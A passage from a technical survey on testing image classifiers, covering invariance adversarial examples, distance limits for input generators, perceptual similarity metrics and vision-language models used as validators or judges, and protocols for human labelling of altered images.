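All such limits assume that a small change preserves an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for counterexamples, which they call invariance adversarial examples, where a small change gives the image a new true label but the model's output stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Such an image passes a test based on an invariance relation, so the tester misses the model's error.

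They worked with MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained models to withstand fairly large changes. Their program made the altered digits in four steps:

1. Take an image, for example an 8, and search the training data for the most similar image of another digit, trying small shifts and rotations to line the two up.
2. Subtract one from the other to find the pixels that differ.
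3. Sort these pixels into groups that lie close together.
4. Apply some of the groups to the 8 and leave the others out, so as to change the digit with as few pixels as possible.

This is the procedure for L0. For L∞, the researchers let each pixel change by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program altered 100 test images for each kind of limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, with an editor that enforced the limit.

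Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label. The unaltered digits served as a control. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 out of 100 of them, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit | Altered by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | program | 55% |
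| L∞ of 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The successful L0 images differed from their originals in 26 pixels on average, about 3% of the image. People kept the original label for 34 of the L0 images and reached no agreement on 18. (Together with the 55 successes this makes 107 images out of 100, so at least one of the counts is wrong.)

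At the same limit, the program succeeded on 37% of its images, while a person with an editor succeeded on 88% of theirs. A failed automatic search is therefore weak evidence that the label is safe within that distance.

Tramèr and colleagues next gave the successful images to several models and counted how often each model agreed with the new human label. All the models in the table agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

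| Model | L0 images | L∞ of 0.3 | L∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, designed to resist small changes | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

The 0.3 column is based on only 21 images, and the ordinary network also got two thirds of them wrong, so training to resist small changes can't be the only cause of the errors. But the ordinary network did best in every column. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, the networks agreed with people less and less. Even networks trained against L∞ changes below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

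The clearest case is a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could change its output from the original label. On the program's 100 images at that distance, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. A tester using an invariance relation would have recorded 96 passes on the program's images. People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 images, and the model departed from the original label on only 4, so at least 33 of those passes were missed failures. These failures don't contradict the proof, which is correct but covers only whether the model keeps the original label.

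DeepHunter's limits for MNIST are somewhat tighter than these, at 15 pixels or an L∞ distance of 0.2. That leaves a modest margin, since changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. For colour photographs, where DeepHunter allows L∞ changes of 50 levels out of 255, there may be no margin at all. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32 levels blended one CIFAR-10 class into another, and changes of 25 levels misled human labellers. In ImageNet, a change of 16 levels can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another of the dataset's classes.

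Random noise of the same size has no such meaning, so DeepHunter's blur and noise are unlikely to produce a shower curtain by accident. A generator that follows the model's gradient is a greater risk. The blended CIFAR-10 images came from a model that had learned to resist very small changes, so a gradient-based generator could produce similar images when testing such a model.

### Why a model trained to ignore small changes fails

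To make a model resist small changes, developers search for the worst change within the distance ε of each training image and train the model to return the original label there. The quantity they try to minimise is

average over (x, y) of the maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

where y is the label of x, Δ is the change, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's output differs from y and 0 otherwise. The label y stays fixed whatever Δ does to the picture.

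Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would label differently. Suppose x is a 3, the nearest such image is a 5 at distance 0.35, and the developer trains the model to give the same label to every image within ε = 0.4 of x. The training then penalises the model for labelling the 5 correctly, so the better the model fits this objective, the more likely it is to misclassify that image.

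A smaller ε avoids this error but can exclude images that keep their label. If the 3 moves two pixels to the side, it is still a 3, but its L2 distance from the original may be greater than that of the 5. A limit that excludes the 5 would then exclude the shifted 3 too, and the model may misread it without the tests detecting the error. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. None of the three common distances is aligned. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple gives an L2 distance of 19, the same as adding random noise that leaves the bird in place. In a colour image 224 pixels square, noise of that size changes each value by about 12 levels.

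Tramèr and colleagues prove that designing an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled image per class, a program could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest of those images. So perceptual distances, which are designed to reflect what people see, can improve on pixel distances but cannot be expected to determine the label correctly in every case.

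A model can learn to ignore meaningful changes and still score 99% on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST containing only tidy digits, centred and straightened, and hardly any images that lie between one digit and another. A model can then rely on features that happen to work for tidy digits, such as the number of bright pixels. This number helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and L∞ changes of 0.4 barely affect it, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. When they also shifted and rotated the training images, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

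### Limits on human robustness

Dai and Gifford (2021) argue in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* that small changes to an image can also alter the label people give it, because their theorem covers every possible way of sorting images into classes.

The theorem concerns all images of n by n pixels that a computer can store with a fixed number of bits. Most of these look like static on an old television. Take any class that contains at least one image and at most half of all the possible images. For any positive number c, the share of the class that can withstand every change to cn + 2 pixels is less than

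2 · exp(−2c²)

With c = 1.5, this share is about 2%. For the other 98%, some change to at most 1.5n + 2 pixels moves the image out of its class. That is 44 pixels (6% of the total) for an image the size of an MNIST digit, and 338 pixels (0.7%) for an image 224 pixels square.

A simple classifier shows where the n comes from. It takes images whose pixels are all either black or white, and calls an image "dark" if fewer than half its pixels are white. In a random image of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of white pixels averages 392 with a standard deviation of 14, which is n/2. About 95% of all images are therefore within 28 pixels of the dividing line, and changing a few dozen pixels is enough to move them across it. Dai and Gifford prove that no other class containing at most half the images can be much more robust to such changes.

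To apply the theorem to people, they imagine a person in a room who sees one image at a time on a screen and picks a label or none. A computer stores each answer and repeats it if the same image comes up again, so every image has exactly one answer. They assume that the person would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is plausible because static does not look like anything. The theorem then applies to the labelled images, since they make up at most half of the total, and a small change can turn most of them into images with no label.

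Dai and Gifford use a line drawing as an example of a small change that people notice. A few thin lines in the shape of a parachute change only a small share of the pixels, but people see a parachute whether the lines are drawn over a photograph or static. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings explain the result only for distances like L0, because the lines can still be large in L2.

The 98% figure may not hold for photographs. The theorem counts all possible images equally, and photographs are such a tiny fraction of these that all of them could belong to the resistant 2%. The theorem also proves only that a damaging change exists, and most changes of the same size might have no effect. It therefore doesn't establish whether changing 338 pixels in a particular photograph is safe.

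The way the numbers grow with image size does carry over. The number of pixels needed to change a label grows in proportion to n, but the total number grows with n², so a limit set as a fixed percentage of the image becomes more permissive as images get larger. DeepHunter's 2% is 15 pixels in an MNIST digit, well below the theorem's 44. In a greyscale image 224 pixels square, it is 1,003 pixels, about three times the theorem's 338 and enough to cover a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall.

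Dai and Gifford also point out that a vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to all small changes, because people are not.

### Setting the limit for a dataset

A tester can still use a distance limit if it comes from the dataset and people have checked it. The method Tramèr and colleagues used to attack models provides most of the steps:

1. For each labelled image, find the nearest image of a different class, using the same distance as the generator. Shift and rotate the candidates slightly first, because two similar digits in different positions look far apart when compared pixel by pixel.
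2. Look at the closest pairs and remove any that are close only because one of the labels is wrong. Call the smallest remaining distance D.
3. Start with a limit below D/2.
4. Make images at the limit. Include some that move from a source image towards its nearest neighbour in another class, as well as ordinary output from the generator.
5. Mix these with unaltered images and ask people to label them without seeing the originals. If the labels change too often, lower the limit and repeat.

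The limit has to be below D/2 because the tester reuses the labels of both images in the closest pair. If each image could change by D/2 or more, the generator might turn a 3 and a 5 into the same picture, which would then have two different expected outputs, at least one of them wrong.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as MNIST shows. Its digits are almost purely black and white, so two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other. The L∞ distance between them is therefore close to 1, and the starting limit is close to 0.5. But at 0.4, below that limit, people saw new digits in 88% of the handmade images. The nearest image of another class in the dataset is only the nearest one collected, and people may change the label at a much smaller distance.

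For street scenes, the distance between photographs is even less useful, because two views of different roads differ at almost every pixel. The tester can instead start from the size of the smallest object that affects the correct output. If a traffic light covers 200 pixels, an L0 limit of 200 or more allows the generator to erase it. The limit should be far lower, because covering the lit lamp alone is enough to change what the driver should do.

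How strong a claim the limit can support depends on how many images people check. If people keep the original label on all of 300 randomly chosen images at the limit, the tester can be 95% confident that they would relabel fewer than 1% of such images, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. This applies only to images made in the same way, because a new generator, or the same generator steered by a new model's gradient, can produce changes within the limit that the 300 images did not include.

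## Screening altered images with similarity metrics and vision-language models

A generator can make thousands of images in an hour, so testers often use a program to reject bad ones before anyone looks at them. Some programs score how closely an altered image resembles its source and reject it if the score is too low. Others are neural networks that classify the altered image as acceptable or not. Both kinds save a lot of labour, but an image whose true label has changed can get past either.

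A perceptual similarity metric is a formula or trained network that scores how alike two images look to people. SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim are four of the best known.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. It compares the brightness of two images x and y using their average pixel values μx and μy, and their contrast using the standard deviations σx and σy. It compares their patterns using the covariance σxy, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both images.

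luminance = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₂/2) / (σxσy + C₂/2)

SSIM = luminance × contrast × structure

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when an image is almost black or almost uniform. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually 6.5 and 58.5. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated patterns score close to 0. Programs normally apply the formula to small overlapping windows and average the results.

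### Metrics built on neural networks

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares what happens inside. At each position in the picture, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called features, which respond to edges, textures or parts of objects. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images, and multiplies each feature's difference by a weight:

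LPIPS(x, y) = sum over layers of [average over positions of ‖w · (a − b)‖²]

Here a and b are the scaled lists for the two images, and w holds the layer's weights. LPIPS is a distance, so 0 means identical.

Suppose a layer has two features, and at one position their values are 3 and 4 in one image and 4 and 3 in the other. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so each feature differs by 0.2. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the layer has 49 positions and the other 48 are unchanged, the layer's average is only about 0.001.

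DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), which Ding, Ma and colleagues published in 2020, also compares network features. It compares each feature's average over the whole picture to measure texture, and its pattern across the picture to measure structure. Two photographs of the same lawn can therefore count as similar even if the blades of grass are in different places.

DreamSim, by Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), combines several large networks to turn each image into a single vector, then compares two images by the angle between their vectors. It responds more to layout, pose and content than the other three metrics.

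The designers of all four metrics used human judgements, but they did not ask people which class an image belonged to.

| Metric | What people judged | What the designers did with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Quality of photographs damaged by compression | Tested the formula |
| LPIPS | Which of two altered patches looks closer to the original | Fitted the weights |
| DISTS | Quality of damaged photographs | Fitted the weights |
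| DreamSim | Which of two generated images looks more like a third | Adjusted the networks |

DreamSim uses comparisons in which all three images were generated from a prompt naming the same category, so the answers contain little information about how much an image has to change before it belongs to another category.

### Similar images can have different labels

The table gives the SSIM, calculated over the whole image at once, for three changes to an example image of a white 5 on a black background. The image is 28 pixels square and has 100 white pixels. The first change moves the digit diagonally, so that only 20 of its white pixels land where the original was white. The second darkens the white pixels to 30% of their original value. The third adds 10 white pixels that close the lower curve and turn the 5 into a 6.

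| Change | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5 |
| Darkened | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Curve closed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6 |

A high score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for label preservation. Any threshold strict enough to reject the 6 also rejects both harmless changes. Small windows would change the scores, because every window of plain black background scores 1, but probably not their order.

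Better metrics reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. LPIPS averages over positions, so a change that alters the label but affects only a small part of the image tends to add little to the score. If people had to say whether the 6 or the shifted 5 looks more like the original, some would reasonably choose the 6. A metric that perfectly predicted their answers would also rate the 6 as closer.

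A tester can reverse a known shift or rotation before comparing the images, so that the score doesn't penalise the change of position. But a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and reversing the rotation restores the 6, so the score is high even though the label has changed. Similarity metrics are more useful for transformations that gradually degrade the picture, such as blur, noise or compression. Within any one of these transformations, a lower score usually means that the object is harder to recognise.

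### Choosing and checking a threshold

A threshold has to come from images that people have labelled. For each transformation, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Make several hundred altered images from many different source images, covering the whole range of strengths.
2. Have people label them, and record whether each image kept its original label. Count an image that nobody can label as having lost it.
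3. Divide the source images into two groups. Keep all altered versions of a source image in the same group, because they resemble each other and would make the final check too easy.
4. Score every altered image in the first group. For each possible threshold, count the accepted images that have lost their label and the rejected images that have kept it, and plot one count against the other.
5. Choose the point on the plot that best suits the test.
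6. Apply that threshold to the second group without adjusting it, and report those results.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show what step 6 might produce for 400 blurred digits.

| | Label kept | Label lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 306 | 12 | 318 |
| Rejected | 34 | 48 | 82 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The screening is right about 354 of the 400 images (88.5%), compared with 85% if every image were accepted. Separate error rates are more informative than this overall accuracy. The screening accepts 12 of the 60 images with lost labels (20%) and rejects 34 of the 340 good images (10%). It reduces the share of accepted images with a lost label from 15% to 3.8%.

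Even so, many of the reported failures could be false positives. Suppose the model changes its output on every image that has lost its label and on 5% of those that have kept it. Without screening, the tester would get 77 reported failures, 60 of them false. Screening would reduce this to about 27, 12 of them false.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a person has to investigate every reported failure, accepting an image that no longer matches its label can waste a lot of their time, while rejecting a good image does little harm because the generator can make another. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy ignores this difference. When most images are good and the metric is weak, the most accurate threshold may accept nearly everything.

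The error rate for lost labels is also less certain than the other error rate. With 12 accepted out of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 32%. The tester can narrow it by sampling more of the strongly altered images. This doesn't distort either error rate much if the strengths stay comparable within each group. But it raises the share of lost labels among the accepted images, so the tester has to calculate that share from the mix of strengths in the real test.

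Ben Braiek and Khomh's DeepEvolution rejects images whose SSIM falls below a tuned threshold, and it uses the same threshold for all its transformations. The shifted and darkened digits show why a separate threshold for each transformation is safer. Thresholds also need recalibrating for each dataset, because a large photograph can be readable at a score where a small one is not.

### Combining several metrics with human labels

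If one metric reacts to brightness and another to shape, a program that receives both can distinguish cases that neither could separate alone. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined 13 metrics in this way. They included SSIM, VIF (the measure behind Δv), several comparisons of pixel values and several of network features. Their tool, HiL-TV, works in a loop:

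1. People mark a small share of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict these answers from the 13 scores.
3. It accepts its own prediction for every remaining pair on which its confidence is above a chosen level, such as 80% or 95%.
4. People mark a few of the uncertain pairs, the classifier trains again, and the loop repeats until no pairs are left.

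This is active learning: people spend their time on the pairs that the classifier can't settle.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on two datasets. The first came from a company that detects defects in power equipment. The company had 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea, and used a generative model to add rain, fog and snow at light, moderate and heavy levels. Two people marked images as invalid if equipment was missing, the picture was badly distorted or the lighting looked unnatural. The company's experts then checked that the changes had neither removed nor added defects, such as cracks in an insulator. A "valid" image in this dataset therefore passed both the experts' check, which concerns label preservation, and the lighting rule, which concerns realism.

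The second dataset consisted of 1,574 CIFAR-10 pairs from the car experiment by Hu and colleagues. A pair was valid if people gave the altered image the same label, "car" or "not car", as the original. This criterion measures label preservation, but for a very easy task. If frost makes a cat unrecognisable, people will probably still answer "not car", and the pair will count as valid.

HiL-TV's reported accuracy covers the whole dataset, including the pairs that people marked, which count as correct. The table therefore adds two calculations. One is the accuracy a tester would get by having people mark the same share of pairs, chosen at random, and accepting all the others. The other is HiL-TV's accuracy on the pairs it classified without human help.

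| Dataset | Share marked by people | HiL-TV | Random marking, rest accepted | HiL-TV, automatic decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96.0% | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Power equipment | 43.0% | 99.0% | 73.9% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.4% |

HiL-TV helps greatly with the power equipment, where only 54.2% of the pairs were valid. On CIFAR-10, 80.7% were valid. Reaching 99% there required marking four fifths of the pairs by hand, and accepting the remaining fifth without checking them would have given 96.5%.

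These are also the best results from 720 configurations for each dataset, so a tester who picks one configuration in advance would probably get somewhat worse results. Ghobari and colleagues had removed the images in the power equipment dataset on which the two markers disagreed, about 13% of the total, which were presumably the hardest. They also used stored answers to simulate the people in the loop, which assumes that people make no new mistakes.

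Individual metrics were far less reliable on the CIFAR-10 pairs than on the power equipment images. The table gives each metric's correlation with the human verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Distance metrics have negative correlations because they fall as images become more alike.

| Metric | Power equipment | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of network features | 0.78 | 0.01 |
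| VIF | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier perceptual loss, a distance between network features | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio, based on squared pixel differences | 0.47 | 0.03 |

SSIM, the best metric for the power equipment images, had a correlation of only 0.11 with whether people kept the label on CIFAR-10, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation. Ghobari and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to CIFAR-10's tiny images, but the different meanings of "valid" probably matter too. A similarity metric should be better at detecting distortion, which made an image invalid in the power equipment dataset, than at detecting a change from "car" to "not car".

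Ghobari and colleagues compared a random forest using all 13 metrics with two screening methods that use one score each. When all the methods learned from the same number of human answers, the random forest was on average 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on VIF. It was 15 points more accurate than a method that measures how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, can rebuild the altered image. Using more metrics requires no additional human work, because setting a single threshold also needs a labelled sample.

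Adding the active-learning loop raised average accuracy by another 7.5 points. Part of this gain arose because people judged many of the uncertain pairs, which left the classifier with easier pairs than the methods it was compared with. The loop saves the tester work, but the gain does not mean that the 13 scores became better at separating good images from bad.

*AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex* (Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati, 2025) notes that training can tolerate moderate errors in the labels. Testing tolerates them less well because each wrong label can produce a false positive or a missed failure. Label accuracy of 96% is therefore less reassuring for a test set than for a training set. If the model under test fails on 4% of the images and the labels are wrong on another 4%, about half the reported failures could be false.

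### DeepNaqqal and GPT-5.1

A network can also learn to recognise invalid images directly from human judgements, without a similarity metric. *DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. It used the 1,000 images that five generators had produced for MNIST and SVHN in Riccio and Tonella's study, plus 480 new ImageNet images from four of those generators. Every image had caused a classifier to predict a label different from the source label. Two crowdworkers had assessed each image, and the experiment included only those on which they agreed about validity.

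DeepNaqqal is built on VGG16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues replaced its final layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid", and trained only these so that a few hundred labelled images would be enough. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. Some generators had made very few valid or very few invalid images, so the researchers added slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies to bring small groups up to a minimum size. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it.

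DeepNaqqal was compared with six other methods, including GPT-5.1, a commercial vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. GPT-5.1 received one altered image at a time, along with a definition of validity for that dataset, and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". It received no labelled examples because, in early trials, the language models copied the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

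Most of the images in these tests were valid, so a program that accepted every image would also score well. It would be right on 96% of the MNIST images (459 of 478) and 81% of the SVHN images (296 of 366), according to the counts Riccio and Tonella published.

| Dataset | DeepNaqqal | GPT-5.1 | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 78.2% | 96.0% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 75.2% | 80.9% |
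| ImageNet | 96.1% | 92.2% | about 95% |

The last figure is an estimate because Maryam and colleagues do not report the share of valid images in their enlarged ImageNet set. In the original study, an older validator, DAIV, accepted every ImageNet image. If it also accepted every image in the enlarged set, its 94.7% accuracy there equals the share of valid images. The share was 91.4% in the original, much smaller set.

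DeepNaqqal therefore does better than accepting every image, but by much less than one would expect from its accuracy. The MNIST test set had about 143 images, of which about six were invalid. Accepting them all gets those six wrong, while DeepNaqqal gets about three wrong. GPT-5.1 did worse than accepting every image on MNIST and SVHN, and probably on ImageNet too.

The advantage almost disappears when the generator is new. Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on images from all generators but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each generator. It averaged 96.0% accuracy on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, compared with 95.9% and 81.0% for accepting every image. A tester with a new generator should probably label some of its output before relying on a validator trained on other generators.

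Averages also hide large errors on images from particular generators. People agreed on the validity of 99 DLFuzz digits and judged all of them valid, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them. DLFuzz makes small pixel changes, so GPT-5.1 may have rejected readable digits because their backgrounds were dirty. Autoencoders have a similar weakness. On the DeepXplore digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that they considered invalid.

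A tester can expose such failures by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid images accepted and the share of invalid images rejected. A program that accepts every image scores 50%, however many of the images are valid. On the DeepXplore digits, DAIV accepted 13% of the valid images and rejected none of the invalid ones, so its balanced accuracy was less than 7%.

All these accuracies measure validity, not label preservation. People read about 362 of the 459 valid MNIST images as the original digit, 5. A perfect validity filter would also pass the other 97 or so. DeepNaqqal cannot detect them because it receives neither the source image nor the expected class.

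We could train the same network to answer a different question, such as whether the image still shows a 5. But it would then be a digit classifier itself, and it might make mistakes similar to those of the classifier under test.

### Asking a vision-language model about the label

A tester can check whether an alteration preserved the label by showing a vision-language model only the altered image and asking it to choose from the task's full list of classes, plus "none of these" and "cannot tell". If the model chooses the source label, the label has probably survived. GPT-5.1 scored 78.2% on MNIST at judging whether each image was a plausible handwritten digit. It did not have to name the digit, so this score does not measure how well it would choose the class.

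Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, used such a judge to check whether the correct answer had survived. They tested vision-language models, not classifiers, on tasks such as matching a caption to a photograph or answering a question about it. VLTest alters the photograph, the text or both. Before running the model under test, it discards altered photographs whose network features are less than 0.90 similar to those of the original. When the model's answer to an altered input then differs from the stored one, the judge, Llama-4-Maverick, makes two decisions:

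1. It compares the altered input with the original and its known answer, without seeing the tested model's output, and returns "preserved", "changed" or "invalid", or abstains.
2. In a separate call it sees the output and decides whether it is correct.

VLTest reports a failure only if the judge returns "preserved" in the first step and "incorrect" in the second. Separating the steps prevents the model's answer from influencing the judge's decision about the correct answer. The second step helps when several answers are acceptable, for example if the model answers "sofa" and the stored answer is "couch".

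In the main experiment, the tested models gave 148,314 answers that differed from the stored ones. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. It classified 14.8% as cases where the correct answer had changed, and in 2.1% it labelled the input invalid or abstained. In the remaining 1.4%, the tested model's answer was correct but worded differently. The confirmation rate was higher when only the photograph had changed (86% to 92%, depending on the task and model) than when the text had changed too.

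Graduate students who had not helped write the paper checked a sample of the confirmed failures. Two of them labelled each input before seeing the model's output, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of VLTest's reported failures, so roughly one in twelve was still false. If all the judge's rejections were correct, only about 75% of changed answers were real failures, so the judge removed most of the false positives that would have come from counting every changed answer.

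These percentages cover only the failures that the judge confirmed. A tester can find the share of real failures that the judge wrongly rejected only by having people label a sample of the rejected cases. The percentages also don't transfer directly to classifiers, because telling whether a blurred sign shows 30 or 80 depends on a small detail, while many questions about a photograph depend on large objects.

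Showing the judge the original image and its answer makes the task easier, because the judge only has to decide whether that answer still holds. But the judge may then accept an altered image that nobody could label without seeing the original. Under the visible-evidence standard, showing only the altered image first is safer. The tester can add the original in a second call and send the altered image to a person if the judge's two answers differ.

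Before relying on a judge, the tester should also check how the transformation affects its labels. *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, by Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, presents a tool that alters images in ways suited to a given use and measures, among other things, how often a vision-language model's label flips. A judge whose labels flip often under mild blur is a poor choice for screening blurred images. The flip rate is computed without human labels, so it can't show whether a flip was a mistake or a correct response to a changed image.

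Planted errors give a more direct check of the judge. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a 2026 study of vision-language models as evaluators, describes adding targeted faults, such as objects that should not be there, to the outputs being evaluated. A tester of digit classifiers could mix in 100 images that people agree show a new digit and 100 strongly altered ones that people agree still show the old digit. The judge should report a changed label for the first group and the original label for the second.

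### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

Suppose an altered image still shows a 5, but the model under test outputs 6, which is a true failure. If the judge also classifies the image as a 6, the screening treats the label as changed and discards the failure. Screening therefore removes true failures when the judge makes the same error as the model.

The judge's overall accuracy can hide this. In an invented example, 10,000 altered images have all kept their labels, and the model is wrong on 800. The judge is wrong on 2% of the images the model gets right but 30% of the images the model gets wrong, because the same images are hard for both.

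| | Images | Judge is wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 9,200 | 184 |
| Model is wrong | 800 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 424 |

The judge is right on 95.8% of all images but dismisses 30% of the true failures. The tester should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately on images where the model's output changed, because a random sample of altered images would consist mostly of easy ones.

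A validator and the model under test are most likely to make the same errors when they have similar parts or learned from similar data. In the ImageNet experiment by Maryam and colleagues, the classifier under test was VGG16, and DeepNaqqal also used VGG16's layers, which it kept unchanged. An image altered to mislead those layers might mislead both. Training DeepNaqqal on images that had already fooled the classifier probably helps, but measuring how much would require a comparison with a validator built on a different network. LPIPS and DISTS carry the same risk if they use features from the network under test.

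Duan and colleagues were more careful about this and tested no models from the same family as their judge. They also chose the network that screens the photographs so that it would not share an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into features, with the models under test. This reduces the risk, but models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web photographs and could all be weak on the same unusual images.

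A second judge from another family helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each judge wrongly dismisses 10% of true failures and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss 1% of those failures, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. A tester can send every disagreement to a person, but people also need to check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

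## Having people label the altered images

Screening programs rely on people to provide the labels used to set their thresholds and to settle the cases the programs can't decide. But people's answers depend on the question, the answer options, the viewing time and the other images they see. A careless study can conclude that an altered image no longer fits its original label when it does, or miss that it no longer fits.

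### Defining the task

Labellers need the same definition of the true label as the tester. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, participants first had to name all 16 categories on the answer screen, which exposes misunderstandings before they affect the results. The instructions should also settle foreseeable disputes, such as whether a cartoon dog counts as a dog. Under the visible-evidence standard, the instructions should tell labellers to report only what they can see in the image.

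The tester then has to choose between an open question ("Which digit is this?") and a question about the old label ("Is this still a 5?"). The second is quicker to answer, but it may suggest a 5 to people who would otherwise have read a 6. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how answer options can have this effect. Participants saw an object from an unusual angle and then chose between two names. Someone who had not recognised a stretcher could reconsider what they had seen after reading the words "stretcher" and "matchstick".

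Asking people whether an altered image still shows a 5 also leaves the tester without a new label when they answer "no", because the image might now show a 6 or only a smudge. Random guesses are also more likely to confirm the old label, since a person who guesses says "yes" half the time but picks the 5 from a list of ten digits only a tenth of the time. Asking what the image shows is therefore the better default. Asking about the old label makes sense when nobody could list the alternatives, for example when an expert checks whether a photograph still shows a particular crack in an insulator.

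### Choosing the images and controls

The tester should draw images at random from everything the generator produced, because the images that passed may include missed failures. If every source image is a 5, labellers will soon start to expect 5s, so the batch needs other digits as well. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, balanced their batches by showing each participant 20 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 human labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image.

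The best source images are ones whose labels people agree on. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses CIFAR-10H to score how uncertain each photograph's label is, and more than 80% of the scores are below 0.1. The other photographs have less certain labels even before anyone alters them, so if people disagree about a blurred version of one, the blur may not be the reason.

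Even with good source images, the study needs unaltered images as controls, as in the car experiment by Hu and colleagues. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), people sorted photographs into 16 classes and got 80.5% right without added noise and 75.1% right with a little random noise, so the noise accounted for about five percentage points of the errors. Without the control result, the noise would seem to have made a quarter of the photographs unrecognisable.

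Without controls, a difficult dataset looks like a destructive transformation. In this invented example, people label blurred digits from two datasets:

| | Originals labelled correctly | Blurred images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 94% |
| House numbers | 85% | 80% |

Compared with the controls, blur raised the error rate by five percentage points in both datasets. Without the controls, the error rates of 6% and 20% on the blurred images would make blur look three times as harmful to house numbers.

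Controls also have to go through the same preparation as the altered images. In the noise experiment, the "noise-free" photographs were already grey and had only 30% of their contrast. In a separate experiment with grey photographs at full contrast, people got more than 90% right, so the preparation probably reduced accuracy more than the noise did. A tester who resizes, crops or compresses images before transforming them therefore needs both the untouched original and a copy that has gone through every step except the transformation as controls.

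It also helps to include images that definitely have a different label, such as real 6s among altered 5s. A labeller who answers "5" to everything would score perfectly on unaltered 5s but get the 6s wrong.

### Writing the answer options

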